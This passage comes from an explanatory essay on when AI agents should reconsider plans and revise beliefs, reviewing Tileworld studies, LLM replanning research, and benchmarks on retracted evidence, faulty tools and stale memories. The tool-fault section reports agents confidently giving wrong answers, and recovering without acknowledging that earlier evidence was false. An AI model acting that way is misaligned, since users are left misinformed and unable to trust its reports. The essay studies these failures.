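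Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, reported a similar comparison that also varied planning time. Their agent moved around a grid 20 squares wide for 15,000 time steps, and making a plan took it 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They varied the speed at which the world changed on a scale from 1 to 80 and measured the agent's score as a share of the highest possible score. When planning took no time, the bold agent outscored the cautious one until the speed reached about 28, after which the cautious agent scored higher. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's score fell most, because it made a new plan before every move.

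Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. They borrowed a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action. The agent's default action is the next step of its current plan, and it deliberates only if it expects the improvement to be worth more than the time spent. This is simpler than calculating the expected value of every possible action, including further thought. Schut and Wooldridge (2002) point out in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* that decision theory was never designed to run on a machine with limited time.

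Even this requires an estimate of what deliberation would achieve, so the Tileworld agent uses a rough substitute. It divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is smaller than the distance to the hole it is heading for, it reconsiders. Suppose its target is six steps away and the average distance is ten. If it expects one new hole, the result is ten, so it keeps going. If it expects two, the result is five, so it reconsiders.

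When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outscored both the bold and the cautious agents at every speed. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered more often as planning became slower, which seems counterintuitive. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can happen in the world while the agent is planning. Another possible reason is that their general formula subtracts the time deliberation takes, while the Tileworld rule doesn't.

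The adaptive agent had advantages that an office assistant lacks. It could see the whole grid, its actions always worked, and the researchers told it how often holes appeared and disappeared. An assistant would have to estimate how often clients move or couriers cancel. Cariani also objects that the rule leaves out obviously relevant facts, such as how many points each hole is worth and how close new holes are.

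### Reopening a plan when one feature looks better

Cariani returns to the filter and override and tries to specify when the override should fire. In the 1990 version of Tileworld, it fired when a new hole was worth more than the current target by a set number of points. This rule takes little computation, but it only works in a game with points. A more general rule would compare how desirable the two options are overall, but that takes nearly as much effort as deliberating, so the override would no longer save any.

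His solution is to compare options on the separate features that make them desirable, using only those features that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. The override fires if the new option is sufficiently better on at least one of them:

*d<sub>i</sub>*(alternative) − *d<sub>i</sub>*(current) > *τ<sub>i</sub>*

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the option's value on feature *i*, and *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the threshold for that feature. The rule applies only when both options answer the same question, such as which courier to use. For the assistant, the features that are easy to check might be price and arrival time, with thresholds of $20 and one day. If the bicycle courier is $30 cheaper than the van, the assistant should compare them properly, including on harder questions such as whether the bicycle courier is insured.

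This is a sensible way to use an override, because a misleading advertisement can waste the assistant's time but can't change the plan by itself. But the rule misses options that are slightly better in several ways. A courier that was $15 cheaper and half a day faster would meet neither threshold, even if the assistant would clearly prefer it. Cariani discusses a similar case in Tileworld, where filling a small nearby hole would give an agent the total score it needs. He handles this by adding progress towards the total as another feature, but a designer has to anticipate such cases.

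Under the rule, the assistant also ignores any advantage that is hard to check. If the bicycle courier costs the same as the van but is much less likely to lose documents, the assistant will never find out. Cariani accepts this, because an agent that investigated every hidden advantage would lose the benefit of having a plan. That is reasonable for a greetings card, but for a signed contract the risk of loss may matter more than anything the assistant can easily check. A designer should therefore probably lower the thresholds when the stakes are high.

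More seriously, only rival options can trigger the override. If the assistant learns that its only source for the address was a directory that contains made-up addresses, it still has no reason to stop under the rule, because no rival has appeared and the van costs the same as before. Cariani lists new beliefs, such as learning that a show has been postponed, among the reasons for reconsidering a plan, but his formal rule doesn't cover them. He also leaves the comparison of his proposal with the alternatives to future simulations.

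### Failed plans and better offers

The assistant's plan can have two kinds of problems, which call for different responses. The plan is defeated if the assistant loses its justification for a belief that must be true for the plan to work, such as the belief that the office is on Mill Street. The plan is overtaken if it would still work but another option would be better.

When an agent learns that a belief behind its plan is false, it should ask whether it still has good reason to think the plan will achieve its goal. Not every false belief defeats a plan. The theatregoer was wrong about the ticket price but can still afford a ticket, so the plan has only become less attractive.

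A reason maintenance system handles only defeated plans, and Cariani's override handles only overtaken ones, so an agent needs both. Bratman and colleagues acknowledged that their design still lacked some parts, including a procedure for checking plans against changes in belief.

Undercutting defeaters are the difficult case. Bratman requires people to reconsider when they come to believe that they can't do what they planned, but an assistant that has just heard about the bad directory doesn't believe that it can't make the delivery. Read literally, Bratman's rule makes this case closer to the expensive theatre ticket, which a person may reasonably ignore. The assistant should still treat the plan as defeated, because the effort of changing course can only justify passing up a slightly better option. It can't replace the missing evidence that the plan will work.

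Once a plan is defeated, the agent has to decide how much of it to keep, a choice that Tewari (2026) models in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. Repairing a plan takes more effort as the damage spreads, while making a new one takes the same effort however far the damage has spread. The agent should therefore repair slight damage and replan once the damage passes a threshold. If even a new plan would be worth less than the alternatives, such as handing the problem to a person, the agent should give up the goal.

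When a step fails, the number of steps the agent has to recheck depends on how the steps are connected. If a plan has ten steps and each depends on the one before, a failure at a random step requires rechecking 5.5 steps on average, including the failed one. If the same ten steps form two independent chains of five, the average is three. If no step depends on another, the agent only has to recheck the failed step.

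Changing a plan can also inconvenience people who rely on it. Tewari represents this as a penalty for each step that changes. Suppose repair has a penalty of 1 and produces a plan worth 4 less than the best one, while replanning has a penalty of 2 and finds the best plan. Before counting changed steps, replanning is better by 3. But if repair changes two steps and replanning changes eight, repair becomes better once the penalty for each changed step exceeds 0.5.

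Tewari concludes that if replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a plan is that other people rely on it. Of Bratman's two reasons for having plans, the effort of deliberation and the need for coordination, only the second would then remain. As language models make planning easier, an agent that ignores the inconvenience to others would replan at nearly every disturbance, and might send a client a slightly better delivery time every hour.

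The argument assumes, as Tewari's basic model does, that a new plan is the best one available, which may not be true when a language model does the planning. Tewari cites a 2026 travel-planning benchmark by Yuan and colleagues in which repair-style methods kept 86–92% of an itinerary, compared with 57–65% for complete replanning. One of these methods also succeeded at least as often as replanning, except when several disruptions occurred at once and the strongest model did the replanning.

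### How often language-model agents should replan

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before every action, which makes them cautious in Bratman's sense. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *Learning When to Plan*. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and search a network in which it could see only nearby points. The model wrote a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never, depending on the run. They ran 100 trials in each environment.

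The model did best in both environments when it planned at intermediate intervals. The games paused while it planned, so the agent that planned at every step lost no time. Its plans seem to have caused its worse results. In the network search, it retraced its path more than any other agent, which suggests that each new plan partly undid the last. Paglieri and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as the longer text the model had to read. They found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text adventure game.

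These results give an agent a reason to keep its plan even if planning takes no time or compute and nobody else relies on the plan. A model that makes imperfect plans can do better by finishing one than by starting several.

Planning at a fixed interval is still crude, because it ignores what has happened. When the researchers told the model to plan only when necessary, it tended to plan either always or never. They therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, and then learned by trial and error, with a penalty for the length of its plans. Without the imitation stage, an agent that learned by trial and error did worse when it was allowed to plan than when it wasn't.

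The trained model scored 0.387 on Crafter, slightly above the much larger untrained model's 0.379, while producing 85% fewer tokens. As judged by another language model, trial-and-error training raised the share of plans it completed from 16% to 20%, and the share it appropriately replaced from 35% to 41%. The gains are modest, and the agent learned in only one game. Much stronger models have appeared since and may respond better to a simple instruction to plan when necessary.

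A higher penalty made the trained agent write fewer plans without greatly reducing its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had begun to plan implicitly, in its weights. Implicit planning saves tokens but makes an agent harder to correct, because there is no list of steps to check against new information when one of its beliefs fails, and no written plan for a person to edit. When people wrote plans for the trained agent, it collected diamonds and so completed Crafter, which it never did alone.

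Other researchers have tried replanning only in response to surprises. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent works with a partner and reconsiders what it is doing when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting, the researchers compared this trigger with three others:

| What triggers a new plan | New plans per episode | Reward |
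|---|---|---|
| Partner contradicts expectations | 2.0 | 1,533 |
| Fixed interval | 43 | 1,490 |
| Completed tasks and held items | 169 | 1,510 |
| Decision by a separate language model | 119 | 1,480 |

Some other triggers did better in particular settings, but none did so consistently. The result supports keeping a plan by default, since the agent lost little by keeping its plan until it had a specific reason to doubt a belief the plan depended on. But the trigger would not help the agent notice a better option that was consistent with everything it expected.

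Replanning also takes some language-model agents significant time and computation. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes agents that send the planner their recent observations, records of failures and messages from other agents. This text grows as they work, so each new plan takes longer. At each opportunity to replan, the proposed controller decides whether to call the planner and, if so, how many tokens and how much time to allow.

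An agent that can't see everything relevant can assume the missing facts, commit to a long plan and replan if something goes wrong, or it can plan only as far as its observations allow. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a long plan risks failed actions, which can be unsafe, while short plans require more calls to the model. Which problem matters more depends on whether the agent can undo the action. *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a 2026 survey, treats the right frequency of replanning as an open question, but suggests that an irreversible action may justify checking much sooner. The assistant can leave its delivery plan alone for most of the week and still confirm the address just before it hands over the only signed copy of the contract.

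## Do language models revise correctly when the evidence in front of them changes?

Suppose the assistant checks the address before it hands over the contract, and learns that the email naming Mill Street relied on the directory that makes up addresses. An independent invoice in the same conversation also names Mill Street. Doyle's reason maintenance system would keep the address, because one of the two recorded reasons for it is still valid. A language model has to work out from the text of the conversation alone what the remaining evidence supports.

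In *Belief Revision* (2024), Wilie and colleagues gave about 30 models new premises that could overturn a conclusion. The models generally struggled to revise the conclusion appropriately.

### Losing one reason out of two

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models in two stages. First, a model read some evidence and answered a question. Then the researchers withdrew part of the evidence, which is different from asserting that it was false, and asked the question again with the whole conversation still in the context window.

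In the simplest task, the model chooses one of three candidates. A candidate with priority wins; otherwise, the highest score wins. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5 and B has priority. The model should choose B, and should still choose B after the researchers withdraw B's priority, because B also has the highest score. In a paired version, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so withdrawing B's priority should change the answer to A.

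The models answered almost every first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same.

The 93.1% overstates how well the models revise. A model that always switched to the best of the other two candidates would score 100% when the answer should change and 0% when it should stay. OLMo-3-7B came close, scoring 98.9% and 0.2%. The models varied widely around the 46.7% average. Five of the ten kept the right answer less than 30% of the time, and the other five kept it more than 60% of the time. Qwen3-32B kept it 97.8% of the time, but the smaller Qwen3-14B kept it only 17.1% of the time.

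Some models also wrote a short reason before their second answer, which shows how the mistake happens. In one case, S had priority and scored 837, X scored 774 and U scored 701. After the researchers withdrew S's priority, Gemma-3-27B correctly stated that the highest score should now decide, but it left S out of the comparison and chose X as having "the highest score at 774". Two Qwen models kept S in the comparison and chose it again.

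Park and colleagues conclude that models often confuse withdrawing the support for a conclusion with withdrawing the conclusion. An assistant that made this mistake would stop believing the Mill Street address when it learned about the directory, even though the invoice in front of it still supported that address. The students who read about the invented firefighters made the opposite mistake by keeping their conclusion after its support was withdrawn.

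### Harder tasks and the opposite error

Park and colleagues adapted three existing benchmarks in the same way. In bAbI, a model reads reports of people's movements and works out where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a set of premises. The table shows average accuracy in percent, when the models answered directly and when they wrote a short reason first:

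| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, direct | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The candidate task gives the clearest evidence about revision. On the other tasks, the models got many of the first questions wrong, so some of their later mistakes may be due to hard questions rather than a failure to revise.

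The FOLIO result also suggests that models make mistakes even when the withdrawn premise is irrelevant, not only when it is one of two reasons for the answer. In one illustration, the premises are that every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat and Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna doesn't affect whether Milo is an animal. Yet in FOLIO cases where the answer should stay the same, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 30.9%. Some models may treat any withdrawal as a reason to be unsure.

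One ProofWriter case tests whether models notice a second reason for a conclusion when the first is withdrawn. The premises state that the bald eagle is blue, that it is big, and that if it is big, it is blue. The researchers withdrew the first premise, but the other two still imply that the eagle is blue. Park and colleagues print the written explanations of five models, all of which missed this. Llama-3.1-8B found the rule that a big eagle is blue but didn't apply it, although the premise that the eagle is big still held.

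The researchers also withdrew the rule, which left nothing to show whether the eagle was blue, so the correct answer became "unknown". Qwen3-32B explained that the statement could no longer be derived but answered that it was false, treating an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one.

In other experiments, some models kept an answer too long. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, made single changes to the premises of logic problems, such as removing a supporting fact or adding one that defeats the conclusion. Qwen3-1.7B handled every added supporting fact correctly, but failed every time Dhanda removed support or added a defeating fact. When the answer should have changed, it kept its old answer 60% of the time. The samples were small, with 20 or 30 problems for each model.

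Removing support in *DeltaLogic* always makes the right answer "uncertain", so a model can pass that part without revising anything. Qwen3-0.6B did so by answering "uncertain" to every changed problem. A fair test has to include cases where removing support changes the right answer and cases where it doesn't, as the test by Park and colleagues does.

Results for Qwen3-4B, the one model tested in both studies, suggest that a model has no fixed tendency to revise too much or too little. On the candidate task, it always changed its answer when a change was needed, but kept its answer only 29.2% of the time when no change was needed. On ProofWriter, it was right 49.0% of the time when the answer should stay the same and 15.4% of the time when it should change. Dhanda found that the model never revised correctly on ProofWriter problems after losing support.

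### Reasoning, instructions and training

Having models write out a reason improved results on all four of Park and colleagues' tasks. On the candidate task, it raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1% to 97.5%, but Mistral-7B rose only from 5.4% to 9.0%. Gemma-3-4B kept the right answer 97.5% of the time with reasons, but changed its answer in only 43.2% of the cases where it should have, down from 55.8%. Reasoning made it less likely to change its answer in both kinds of case.

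The researchers also tried adding instructions to the second stage, such as telling the model to judge from the remaining evidence and keep its answer if that evidence still supported it. Across five models and four tasks, these instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same. General advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points. On one FOLIO problem, both kinds of instruction led Gemma-3-4B to answer "unknown" whether or not the premise that settled the question was still in force. This corrected its answer for the case where the premise had been withdrawn, but made its answer wrong where the premise still held.

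Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. The researchers trained five models on 500 to 1,000 examples from each task. On new examples of the same task where the answer should stay the same, accuracy rose by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the candidate task, so models of this size can learn it. But training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on average, and Llama-3.1-8B became worse at FOLIO. Much of what the models learned may have been specific to choosing candidates.

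An agent might avoid some of these errors if it knew when to look at the evidence again. Park and colleagues asked the models whether what they had retained from their first assessment was enough or whether they needed to revisit the original evidence. When nothing had been withdrawn, the models asked to revisit it at most 4% of the time on average. They asked more often after a withdrawal, but on three of the tasks they asked less often when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, they also made more errors when the answer should stay the same.

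These reports would be a poor way to decide when to check an answer, because a model can't determine whether its answer still holds until it has checked. They also varied with the wording of the question and may not match how the model uses the evidence. An assistant would be safer rereading the relevant messages whenever one of its sources loses credibility.

### Keeping beliefs that the news doesn't affect

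*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests models against the AGM postulates, the formal conditions for rational revision. It covers success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality, along with preservation, which concerns the stability of unrelated beliefs. It also covers the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, which extend the theory to a series of revisions. Under one of these, if the assistant hears that the client has moved, and then that the client has moved to Hill Street, it should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second message.

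On a benchmark of 2,400 invented scenarios, all seven models satisfied the success and consistency conditions at high rates, meaning they usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated preservation and inclusion. Inclusion limits what an agent may add, and the benchmark uses it to test for minimal change.

The good results on success and consistency are less impressive than they sound, because an agent could satisfy both postulates by accepting each new statement and forgetting everything else. Pollock and Gillies argued that an agent can be right to break a postulate, but their argument applies only when the new information bears on the belief. It doesn't justify the failure that *AGM-Bench* reports, in which a model drops beliefs that the new information doesn't affect.

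Over a series of revisions, the models kept information that later statements had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but they got worse more quickly as revisions accumulated. An assistant that handles one correction well may therefore still fail to keep track of many corrections over a long conversation.

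### Following beliefs from turn to turn

A final answer can't show when a model went wrong, and a model may reach the right answer after holding several wrong beliefs. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list, after each turn, every hypothesis that still fits the evidence. A program checks each list. In one task, the hypotheses are rules about sets of three numbers. In the other, they are faults in an electrical circuit, and the evidence is a series of instrument readings.

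Suppose the possible rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum is above 10, and that they span no more than 5. The model is told that 3, 8, 1 follows the rule. The numbers don't ascend and they span 7, so only the rule about the sum survives. Then the model receives a correction that 3, 8, 1 doesn't follow the rule. It now has to reject the rule about the sum and bring back the other two, which is a case of reinstatement.

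Xu and colleagues distinguish three failures:

- Failed Stay: the right list stays the same, but the model's list is wrong.
- Failed Update: a correction changes the right list, and the model doesn't arrive at the new one.
- Failed Isolation: the model is right until the researchers add irrelevant text, which makes its list wrong.

They ran each test three times and counted it as failed if the model made the error in any run, which makes the rates higher than those for single runs. The older of their two main models, Qwen2.5-7B, failed at least 97% of the tests of every type. The table gives the percentage of tests that the newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, failed:

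| Task and failure | No help | Instructions | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules: Stay | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Number rules: Update | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Number rules: Isolation | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 41.9 |
| Circuits: Stay | 43.2 | 47.4 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Circuits: Update | 62.7 | 63.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Circuits: Isolation | 95.4 | 81.4 | 16.3 | 34.9 |

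The model was instructed to keep track of the valid evidence, ignore everything else and restore a hypothesis when a correction removed the evidence against it. This is roughly what a reason maintenance system does, but the instructions made Qwen3.5-9B slightly worse at staying and updating. Reinforcement learning that rewarded lists close to the correct one helped much more.

This training also carried over from one task to the other, unlike most of the fine-tuning by Park and colleagues, possibly because both tasks involve eliminating hypotheses from a list, so a method learned on one works on the other. It made the model much better at ignoring irrelevant text, even though the training included none. Qwen3.5-9B had only 43 isolation tests for each task.

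The researchers also stopped the conversations partway and asked the models to rank all the hypotheses. After a correction, untrained models often still ranked the restored hypotheses low, as if the withdrawn evidence still counted against them. Sometimes a model ranked a correct hypothesis first and then left it out of its answer.

### When a tool returns something false

In these experiments, the researchers told the model what had changed. An agent that uses tools may receive a false result without warning and have to notice the problem itself.

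*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) studied agents answering HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The study took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a corrupted one, and let the agent continue from there with working tools. It did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

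The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. Recovery depended most on the model. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of runs, depending on the conditions, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%. But in 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when results were missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually failed to notice a false result that read well.

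A correct final answer is weak evidence that the agent revised a belief, because a later search may have supplied the fact or the model may have known it from training. The agent may also have noticed the error without mentioning it. This hardly matters for a single question, but if an assistant has already copied a tool's false result into its notes or an email, a silent recovery leaves that copy uncorrected, and the user doesn't learn that the tool is unreliable.

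Agents do much worse in some other settings. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with faulty tools, including files, databases and a web server. The agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs, and in 6–26% they ended by confidently giving a wrong answer. Some of the difference may come from how long the faults lasted. In the HotpotQA runs, only one result was false and every later tool call worked normally. Kaynar and colleagues also varied the duration of the fault, and an agent can't recover the truth by calling a tool that is still broken.

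Agents notice a fault much more often when the tool reports it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and introduced one fault into each run. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20–60%. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they recognised a wrong value.

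An error message is an explicit defeater, but to notice a wrong value, the model has to compare it with something else it knows, such as comparing a reported fuel level with the tank's capacity. Kraishan asked two of the models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction made no difference, as they noticed 59.6% of wrong values with it and 60.6% without it.

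It is unclear how much models benefit from longer reasoning here. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models' rate of noticing faults was 9.3 percentage points lower. They changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. But Kaynar and colleagues found that removing an agent's written reasoning increased false answers by 8.3 points. The two results can both be right because Kaynar and colleagues compared agents with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared models that also differ in their training.

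A separate program that checks the agent's work has helped more than instructing the agent to be careful. Kaynar and colleagues built one that compared the agent's claims with the tools' output and gave the agent corrections to make. It raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

### Would stronger models do better?

Across the experiments, models respond well to new information given as a direct statement or an error message, but they are less reliable at working out which of their earlier conclusions it affects. The results differ on whether models revise too much or too little, which seems to depend on the model and the task.

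Most of the evidence comes from models that newer ones have overtaken. The largest model that Park and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and its results are mixed evidence on whether larger models do better. It almost solved the candidate task. But even when it wrote out its reasons, it was right in only 62.6% of FOLIO cases and 48.8% of ProofWriter cases where the answer should stay the same. In a smaller trial of the number-rule task with irrelevant text added, Xu and colleagues found errors in 46.7% of cases for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2.

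Newer models seem to handle ordinary tool errors well. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents advice on recovering from tool errors while they edited files and issues in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The advice eventually helped GPT-4o mini, but Sol and Claude already completed every case from which recovery was possible. The prompt supplied the text the agents had to write, so this tested whether they could carry out a known task, not whether they could work out what to believe. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that tolerance of faults improves with model size 3.66 times more slowly than basic task performance. If that continues, larger models will get better at recovering from faults, but they may also take on longer tasks in which more can go wrong.

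Park and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so we don't know whether the leading models would keep a conclusion that a second reason still supports. They also name the statement they are withdrawing and immediately repeat the question, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can revise without those prompts, which is harder. In practice, an assistant is more likely to be working on something else when it reads that a directory invents addresses, and nobody will then ask it where the client's office is.

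## Do agents notice when a stored memory no longer holds?

Within one conversation, the old fact and the new one are usually both in the model's context. With external memory, they can be recorded months apart. Suppose an assistant stores a client's address on Mill Street in March. In May it reads a message saying that the client's new receptionist on Hill Street signs for parcels, and in July it has to book a courier. To avoid sending the courier to Mill Street, the assistant has to either notice the conflict when it reads the message in May, or find both records in July and decide which to believe.

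### New facts that don't mention the old ones

The May message never says that the client has left Mill Street. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, in which a later observation makes an earlier belief untenable but no message denies the belief, corrects it or marks it as out of date.

In the simpler cases, both observations concern the same thing. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities at a flat they just rented in Portland. In the harder cases, a change in one part of someone's life affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day says they broke a leg playing basketball, and the model has to infer that this changes how they get to work.

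The STALE benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, which language models generated and human experts reviewed and edited. Each scenario puts the two observations in separate conversations, within a history of up to 150,000 tokens that is mostly about other things. The researchers then ask three kinds of question. For the cyclist, they might be:

- Does the user still commute by bike? (state resolution)
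- Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan? (premise resistance)
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? (implicit policy adaptation)

The best existing system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an acceptable answer 55.2% of the time, while GPT-5.4 managed 15.7%. Newer models have since overtaken both. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers for Gemini, for the much weaker GPT-4o mini, and for GPT-4o mini with CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built as a repair:

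| Question | Conflict | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Same attribute | 92.0 | 30.0 | 91.0 |
| State resolution | Knock-on | 69.0 | 9.5 | 89.0 |
| Premise resistance | Same attribute | 30.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Premise resistance | Knock-on | 14.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Policy adaptation | Same attribute | 71.0 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Policy adaptation | Knock-on | 55.0 | 1.5 | 43.0 |

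When asked directly, Gemini identified most of the outdated beliefs, but it usually went along with requests that assumed they were still true. Ordinary instructions often contain such assumptions. For example, a user who types "send the contract to Mill Street" assumes the client is still there.

Some scenarios require a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports. In one, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in their boot. The benchmark treats the belief that the user lives in Portland as invalid, but the user might be on holiday. A careful assistant would stop relying on the old belief and ask whether the user has moved.

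### Finding the new fact and still using the old one

Only some of these errors happen because the system fails to find the new evidence. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, which scored highest of the five existing memory systems they tested, at 17.8% overall. When the new observation arrived, LightMem's search returned the related old memory in its top three results 60.5% of the time. But it flagged only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

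For the first two kinds of question, LightMem later retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time. Even when it had the new evidence, it didn't treat it as a defeater and failed 99.0% of the premise-resistance questions.

Other records in the context can also interfere with a model's answers. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two ways of filing memories. For each of the 468 questions, both returned the same statement first, and only the records after it differed. When the records showed no dates, the answering model's accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between the two methods.

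CUPMem tries to resolve conflicts with stored memories when a new observation arrives. A model extracts possible changes to the user's situation, then reviews the older memories that each change might affect, including those about other areas of life. For example, an injury leads it to review the user's routines. It keeps each memory, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown. The model that answers questions may rely only on memories that have passed this review.

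With the same underlying model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated beliefs and refusing requests based on them. It helped less with policy adaptation, where it scored well below Gemini without any such system. A model that knows the user can't cycle, for example, can rule out a cycling plan but still has to come up with a better one.

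CUPMem also relies on a list of life areas that its designers fixed in advance. Chao and colleagues call CUPMem a prototype for that reason and suggest that future work should avoid using such a list.

### When the two facts never meet

The plain language models in *STALE* had both observations in their context. By contrast, an agent with a large memory receives only the few records its search returns, and these may not include the defeater.

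That is the problem in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. In its revoked-key example, a library uses a model signed with a key, and the assistant has already recorded that all three pass when it hears about the revocation. Wang and colleagues define when a version of an object passes:

*pass*(*v*) = *own*(*v*) ∧ *pass*(*u*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ *pass*(*u*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *own*(*v*) means that nothing is wrong with *v* itself, and *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>n</sub> are the things *v* directly depends on. The library therefore passes only if the library, the model and the key are all sound. Revoking the key makes all three fail, although nobody has changed the library or the model.

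Wang and colleagues argue that no reader, however capable, can reliably tell from a limited selection of records that a stored memory no longer holds. For example, two memory stores might both record that the library passed and be identical except that one also records that the key has been revoked. If the user asks to publish the library and the search returns the same ten records from each store, none of which mentions the key, the reader cannot tell which store the records came from.

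The agent now sees exactly the same text in both cases, so it will make the same decision, or choose with the same probabilities. Publishing the library is a mistake if the key has been revoked, and holding it back is a mistake if it hasn't. The agent can avoid both mistakes only by running the check again, which the memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The argument applies to an agent that decides from its first set of records, shown exactly as stored. An agent that kept searching could look up what the library uses, then what the model uses, and eventually find the news about the key. But it would have to do this for every stored verdict, including those that still hold, and each search could miss a link.

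Putting the missing record in view would not be enough either. In 318 simulated cases, the agent had a record about the failed object in front of it but relied on a stale pass without checking, and it published 199 of the objects. When the researchers showed the whole store to both the model that wrote the memory and the agent that read it, the agent published 25% of the objects that had a failure further up the chain. It had all the stored facts it needed but didn't always connect them.

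### Recording the dependency while it is in view

The assistant can't see the key when it decides whether to publish the library, but it could when it first checked the library. The user had pasted a build log that listed what the library used. Wang and colleagues' proposed memory system, Tether, records the connection at that point.

After each session, a language model writes short records of what it learned. When it records a verdict, it also lists the exact versions the verdict depends on. In this case, it links the library to the model and the model to the key.

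When the agent later needs the verdict on the library, a short program follows these links through the whole store. If any linked item has failed, has no settled verdict or has a newer version on record, the program presents the library's verdict as unsettled. The agent sees only that it has no valid pass for the library, not the links or what went wrong, so it runs the check. The design is Doyle's reason maintenance system, with a language model reporting the reasons.

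The program leaves the stored verdict unchanged and recomputes each time whether to withdraw it. In a variant that saved withdrawn verdicts as unsettled, the model that maintained the memory later treated that status as if someone had reported it. It then left more failed objects marked as passing, and the agent published 2.0% of the objects that had an upstream failure, compared with 0.3% for the standard version.

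Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a generator of simulated histories about software, research and manufacturing. Its main dataset has 720 requests covering 2,903 objects. Failures always arrive at least five sessions after the verdicts they undermine, and each notice names only the object that failed. A separate tool can always determine whether an object passes. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the memories and acted on them:

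| Memory | Published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object | Checks per unaffected object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Separate facts, all flushed after a failure | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

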